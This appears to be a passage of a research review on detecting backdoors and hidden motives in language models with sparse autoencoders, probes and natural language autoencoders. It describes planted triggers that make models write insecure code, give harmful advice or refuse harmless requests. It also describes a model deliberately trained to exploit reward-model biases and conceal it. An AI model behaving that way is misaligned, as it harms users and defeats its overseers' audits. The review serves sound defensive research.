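| BEEAR | 17.3% | about 90% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | about 90% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Resetting SAE features | at most 10.8% in most settings | at most 15.4% in most settings |

The figures for the existing defences are averages for Llama-3.1-8B, while the last row covers three models. Resetting features was the only defence that worked well against both kinds of attack, but the researchers needed a clean copy of the model and examples of the trigger to choose which features to reset.

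Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two SAE designs on a small language model. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the model wrote database code that was open to a common attack, and when it gave 2023, the code was usually safe. One design, a crosscoder, learned from the activations of the original and backdoored models side by side. The other learned from the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar scored each dictionary by the single feature that best distinguished inputs with the trigger from the rest:

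score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of inputs flagged by the feature that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of inputs containing the trigger that are flagged. At the main layer tested, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test, because a feature counted as active only on the 5% of inputs that activated it most, while 20% of inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could flag only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The feature may have responded to many more triggered inputs, but responses outside the top 5% did not count towards the score.

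The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features did worse than a feature active on a random 5% of inputs, which would score about 0.08. This suggests that the crosscoder had not trained properly, so the comparison is weak evidence about the design. Kumar acknowledges that a crosscoder with a different method of limiting active features might narrow the gap.

The experiment also shows that a backdoor can have little effect on an average score. At the main layer, the difference between the original and backdoored models accounted for only 0.9% to 1.4% of the variance in activations. A dictionary could fail to capture any of the changes from the extra training, including the backdoor, and explain only about one percentage point less of the variance.

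### From one trigger to others

If different backdoors share features, an auditor could still use features found with known triggers to look for an unknown one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested this on backdoors with effects including harmful advice, refusals of harmless requests and misclassified sentiment. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they found the ten SAE features whose activations differed most between the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

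They then suppressed each of the five features in models with other backdoors. As a baseline, they suppressed the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts, which they had calculated from a single backdoor. The table shows the reduction in the attack's success rate:

| Backdoor | SAE feature 33881 | Best of the five features | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 77% |
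| Harmful advice for one country | 79% | 81% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment, by editing weights | 42% | 42% | 2% |

The best-of-five column overstates performance because the best of the five was chosen for each backdoor after the results were known. But feature 33881 alone beat the baseline on three of the four backdoors. Results were weakest for the backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, so the shared features may depend partly on how the attacker plants the behaviour.

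Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on SAE features from one backdoor and found that it recognised triggered prompts for other backdoors better than their baselines did. A monitor like this could help detect an unknown trigger once someone uses it, but it would not help an auditor whose test prompts do not include the trigger.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

In a more realistic test, the auditor does not know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The researchers had first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which described 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes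 and avoided telling people to see a doctor.

The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use tools. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of these habits, not just list them. The cause was that the model knew about the supposed biases and was exploiting them.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Without the autoencoders, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

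An SAE did not reliably help, whether or not the auditor could search the training data. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward-model biases. The researchers had trained it on general text that did not include the fictional study. In an earlier experiment with the same misaligned model, auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data and failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the study. This is stronger direct evidence than the purple-bird example that a dictionary can lack the one feature an auditor needs.

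The natural language autoencoder was also trained on general text, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so unlike the SAE, it began training with knowledge of the study already in its weights. An auditor could do the same with a real model, so this advantage is legitimate, but it means the comparison does not isolate the benefit of describing activations in English. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

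The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder used activations from just before the middle of the model. Feature descriptions from autoencoders trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias. An auditor who chose the later layer would probably have missed the motive, however many descriptions they read.

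When the auditor could search the documents used in the model's initial training, the autoencoder didn't help. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. It did worse when it could search all the training data, because it mostly searched the later stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the auditor expected misalignment to come from those stages.

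No study of planted behaviour seems to have tested whether an SAE's or autoencoder's reconstruction score predicts the success of an audit that uses it. The closest evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who counted references to reward-model bias on nine prompts as the autoencoder trained. The references generally became more common, but spiked about halfway through training for reasons the researchers do not understand. They studied only one misaligned model, so their results cannot show whether a higher reconstruction score would make an audit more likely to succeed.

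### Looking for something known or unknown

If a tester already knows what to look for, a probe is usually a better choice than an SAE. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons from 2025. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Classifiers trained on SAE features for Gemma-2-9B did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce, wrongly labelled or mostly of one class. The other comparison used 500 concepts, and the SAE did worse than four simpler methods, including a linear probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

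A likely reason is that an SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. If the SAE has dropped the concept or split it among several features, a classifier that is given only the features is at a disadvantage.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still useful despite these results, because they are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for. For instance, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can use an SAE to generate thousands of candidate concepts, then select those that predict clicks. In another case, researchers used SAEs to study which chatbot answers people preferred in training data. They found that people often preferred toxic answers, which is useful to know before training a model on those preferences.

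An SAE feature can lead to a discovery even if it is unreliable. Once an SAE has suggested "surprise" as a reason for clicks, the researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and check the relationship without the SAE. This check can also reveal surprising headlines that the feature missed. A monitor that relied on a feature with the same gap would fail to give some warnings.

Discovery does not require a complete dictionary either, because one finding is valuable even if the SAE missed ten others. But for the same reason, a successful discovery is no evidence that there is nothing else to find. SAEs also do not always make discovery easy, as in the audit of the misaligned model, where the SAE did not help the auditor look for something unknown.

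Probes, by contrast, need labelled examples, so a tester has to know roughly what kind of behaviour to look for. They may still work when the tester doesn't know the trigger. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work in which researchers used the activations of "sleeper agent" models to detect planted deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests had missed.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a developer searches a model's features and reports that none of them represents deception. How reassuring this is depends on the detection rate, the chance that the same search would have found something if the model were deceptive. Let p be the probability of deception before the search and d the detection rate. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is:

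p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

With an initial probability of 10%:

| Detection rate | Probability of deception after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

A search with a detection rate of 15%, the best result in the audit, barely changes the probability. Ten independent searches would lower it to about 2%, but repeated searches with the same tool are not independent. If the tool reads the wrong layer or the dictionary lacks the feature, all ten can fail for the same reason.

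Variance explained and loss recovered cannot replace d in this formula, because a dictionary can score highly on both without containing the feature the search needs.

Barez and colleagues discuss this inference for what they call proxy models, more readable models that stand in for the original, such as SAEs and cross-layer transcoders. A proxy can produce the same outputs by a different method, so the original may contain a deception circuit that the proxy lacks. They conclude that a developer could claim only to have found no such mechanism in the proxy, which is far from a useful safety guarantee. A feature with a harmless description might also contribute to deception, so searching the descriptions for suspicious words could miss it.

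They recommend stating what the search covered. For example, a developer could say that it found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. Coverage can be much smaller than readers expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token with a natural language autoencoder becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors can examine only parts of long conversations.

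Stating the coverage tells readers where the developer looked, but not how likely the search was to find any deceptive behaviour there. To estimate that, a developer could plant deceptive behaviour in some copies of the model, leave others unaltered to measure the rate of false alarms, and give them all to auditors who do not know which are which. If the auditors found the behaviour in all of 20 independently altered copies, the developer could be 95% confident that the detection rate for behaviour planted in that way was above 86%.

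The rate might not apply to other kinds of behaviour. BEEAR, one of the defences that Zeng and colleagues tested, stopped most attacks when the attacker had changed the labels of training examples but very few when the attacker had left the labels unchanged, even though the resulting backdoors did the same thing. A developer who had tested only attacks with changed labels would have greatly overestimated the protection. Deception that emerges during ordinary training could differ even more from anything researchers have planted.

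The tool also has to suit the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, even if other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. The 12% to 15% success rate at finding a hidden motive would then not indicate the chance of finding a trigger phrase.
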